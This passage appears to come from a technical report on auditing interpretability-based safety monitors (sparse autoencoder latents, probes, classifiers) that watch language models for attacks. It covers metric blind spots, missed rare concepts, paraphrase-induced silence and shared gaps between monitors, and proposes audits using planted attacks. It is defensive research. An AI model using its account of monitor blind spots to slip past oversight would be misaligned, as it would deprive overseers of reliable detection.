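The evidence is better for concepts that appear only after training. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of photographs from ten classes, then repeated the training without one class, tench, a fish. When the training data included tench, a single TopK latent detected it with an F1 of 0.98. Without tench in training, the best combination of latents reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the best score dropped from 0.87 to 0.74. In that last case, 94% of the alarms were correct, but they caught only 61% of the tench. Detection of the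 other nine classes hardly changed, so an average over familiar concepts would not have revealed the drop.

Even the score of 0.80 is optimistic for a monitor, because the researchers used labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination. People building a monitor would have no labelled examples of attacks that don't exist yet.

### Average scores that hide the gap

The most common check on a dictionary is to replace the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as

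$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's loss when all the activations in that layer are set to zero. Gao and colleagues report a fidelity of 98.2% for their dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also report that GPT-4 with these reconstructions had the loss of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

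Both figures describe the same dictionary. Fidelity looks high because it is measured against zeroing the layer's activations, which damages the model so badly that almost any replacement does better. If the original loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, a fidelity of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 is small next to the increase of 10 from zeroing, but language models need a lot of extra compute to improve by 0.18.

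Comparing models by compute gives a less misleading average, but the average can still hide a failure on a rare concept. If the dictionary completely erased a concept that appears on one token in a million and raised the loss there by 5, average loss would rise by 0.000005, and fidelity in the example above would fall by 0.00005 percentage points.

A different weakness of interpretability scores is that they hardly test whether a latent fires on all the texts that fit its description. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most. A second model gets the description and 100 texts, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, and has to tell them apart. This tests whether the description fits the texts on which the latent fires. But if a concept appears in one text in 10,000 and the latent misses half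 of those, the chance that the 50 random texts include even one missed case is about 0.25%.

Dead latents have no activating texts, so these tests leave them out. Korznikov and colleagues say so, and at most 1% of the latents in their SAEs were dead. But some labelling pipelines drop dead latents without reporting how many. A dictionary could then have an average score of 0.9 even if two thirds of its latents never fire.

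### Random directions that pass the tests

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much the standard scores depend on what an SAE has learned. They trained three deliberately handicapped versions. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and another kept its random encoder weights. In the third, decoder directions could change, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. On language models, the best of these came close to fully trained SAEs on every measure:

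| Measure | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is not very random, so the result is less damning than it looks. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller language model tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. The versions with fully frozen parts explained much less variance, 0.58 and 0.60.

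Detecting a concept with a single latent is the measure closest to a watchlist alarm, and even completely random decoder directions did well on it. At one sparsity level they scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, while guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs in general. A good benchmark score therefore gives a developer weak evidence that the latents on a particular watchlist work.

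### What zero firings can tell you

Suppose a watched latent has not fired on any of $N$ independent tokens. As with the count of dead latents, the chance of this is about $e^{-pN}$ at a firing rate of $p$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The rate is therefore below about $3/N$, with 95% confidence. For 10 million tokens, this is 3 in 10 million. A latent just under that limit would still fire about 300 times a day in a service that handles a billion tokens a day.

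Tokens from the same document aren't independent, which weakens the bound. If each document has 100 tokens and a latent fires on all of them or none, 10 million tokens count as only 100,000 observations, and the bound rises a hundredfold to 3 in 100,000.

Silence in live traffic is even harder to interpret because there may have been nothing to detect. If one conversation in a million contains an attack, a perfect monitor has a 37% chance of staying silent through a million conversations, and a dead latent would also stay silent.

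### Measured losses and inferred ones

The paraphrase and tench experiments measured lost detection directly, as did the tests in which Google's averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. All were done in research or pre-deployment testing, so they don't show how often a monitor in use misses an attack for the same reasons.

Comparisons with supervised classifiers are more indirect. On the ten classes of photographs, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.998 for a linear classifier, 0.897 for the best combinations of TopK latents, and 0.752 for ReLU. The classifier had an unfair advantage because they scored it on its own training data and it could use the labels more freely. Still, the embeddings clearly contain nearly all the information needed to separate the classes, and the selected latents miss some of it.

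Information that no single latent captures well may be spread over many latents instead of missing from the dictionary. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. For one common structure, the strand, a probe on the activations had an F1 of 0.82, while the best single latent had 0.51. But a probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the original probe's score in the main part of the model. The weakness therefore came mostly from relying on one latent, as a watchlist does.

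A refusal that Anthropic traced in April 2025 is even weaker evidence. A user had spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one, and the model refused. The researchers traced the refusal backwards with a transcoder and found units for harmful requests, but most of the influence on those units came from error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The researchers could not explain why the model refused, but they also found that it refuses a harmless question about how to detect a "B O M B". This is a real gap in what the transcoder explains, but no alarm would have failed, because the units for harmful requests fired.

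### An audit with numbers

No single check covers all of these routes, but most are cheap once a developer has labelled examples.

| Check | What to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate histogram | Each watched latent's rate over at least 10 million tokens of real traffic | A normal rate on the wrong text |
| Outlier severity $\gamma$ and effective rank | Both values, from one batch of activations | Gaps in particular concepts |
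| Similarity counts | Latents with a similarity above 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to each watched latent | Parts of a concept with dissimilar directions |
| Second seed | Share of watched latents with a close counterpart in a new SAE | Concepts that both SAEs lack |
| Recall per concept | Share of labelled examples that raise the alarm | Concepts without labels |
| Planted positives | Misses among 300 test attacks | Attacks unlike the planted ones |

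The histogram should flag watched latents that never fire and those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Counting documents as well as tokens is worthwhile because tokens from the same document are not independent. In the opening example, the histogram would show nothing wrong.

A high $\gamma$ warns that many latents may start out dead unless the SAE subtracts the mean. One common measure of effective rank is

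$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. For the DNA model Evo1, this is at most about 4 out of 4,096 dimensions, far below the 2% mark for whitening. For language models, the more useful signal is probably a sudden change in either number after an update.

Similarity counts can help find the missing parts of a split concept. If the three malware latents share a component, the second and third may appear among the nearest neighbours of the first, and someone can then read their examples.

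Training again with a second seed shows which watched latents are likely to survive retraining. Good scores on other tests can't replace this second run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

To measure recall per concept, a developer needs texts that people have labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a simple procedure, which computes precision $P$ and recall $R$ for every pair of latent and concept and assigns each concept the latent with the highest

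$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the opening example, the first latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. An alarm that fires when any of the three latents does would have an F1 of 1. The developer should choose latents on one set of examples and measure recall on another, because the best of 100,000 latents will look good partly by luck.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) guards against chance results by giving every latent a fake twin that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link to the labels. A latent qualifies only if it is clearly more useful than its twin. For sentiment in film reviews, 129 of 512 latents qualified, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. But the method first kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which would probably remove the rarely active latents that a safety watchlist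 needs.

Planted positives test the whole alarm, including its threshold. If the alarm catches all 300 planted attacks, we can infer, as we did for zero firings, that its miss rate is below about 1%. That upper limit rises to 1.6% with one miss and 2.1% with two. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 attacks without a miss.

These limits hold only if the planted attacks are independent draws from the kind of attack the monitor will face. Ten paraphrases each of 30 attacks may be little more informative than 30 tests, which would put the limit near 10%. In the opening example, ten varied malware requests would have a 99.9% chance of revealing the gap, but 300 requests that all belonged to the first latent's half would not reveal it. A good set therefore varies wording, language, length and format, and includes matched negatives to measure false alarms. The same set works for probes and reward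 models, though the developer of a reward model must first set a threshold using responses of known quality.

For TopK SAEs, the audit should also record each watched latent's margin, which is how far its pre-activation lies above the cutoff. Huang and colleagues found that the latents closest to the cutoff went silent on a paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Auditors could therefore treat a shrinking margin as a warning before any planted attack goes undetected.

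These checks need repeating after each update of the language model, with the same planted attacks so that the results are comparable. If the alarm caught 300 of 300 attacks before an update and 285 afterwards, the update has lowered recall by about 5 percentage points, even if fidelity and the histogram look the same. The set also needs new attacks over time, or it will test only for old ones.

### Whether several monitors cover each other's gaps

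Using more than one monitor helps because one can catch attacks that another misses, but the benefit depends on the monitors missing different attacks. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. If the second instead misses 60% of the attacks that the first misses, 6% get past both.

The available evidence suggests that similar monitors tend to share gaps. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with between 16,000 and 1 million latents on the same layer, and found that larger ones mostly had high reconstruction error on the same text as smaller ones. They didn't measure missed attacks, so the overlap in missed attacks could be smaller. Still, a second, larger SAE is unlikely to provide an independent check. Probes trained on the same data can also share faults, as the prompt-injection probe and the word-count classifier did when both flagged harmless look-alikes.

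Combining different kinds of monitors should work better. A probe on the original activations doesn't depend on whether a concept has a latent, and it can use information spread over many latents. An SAE might reveal something nobody thought to collect labels for. A classifier that reads only the text is unaffected by changes inside the language model. The monitors also have to run in parallel, so that any one of them can raise the alarm, although their false alarms then add up.

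Developers can use the planted positives they already have to measure how often two monitors miss the same attacks. If each monitor misses 30 of 300 attacks and their misses are independent, about 3 attacks should get past both. If 18 do, the second monitor catches only 12 of the 30 attacks that the first one misses.
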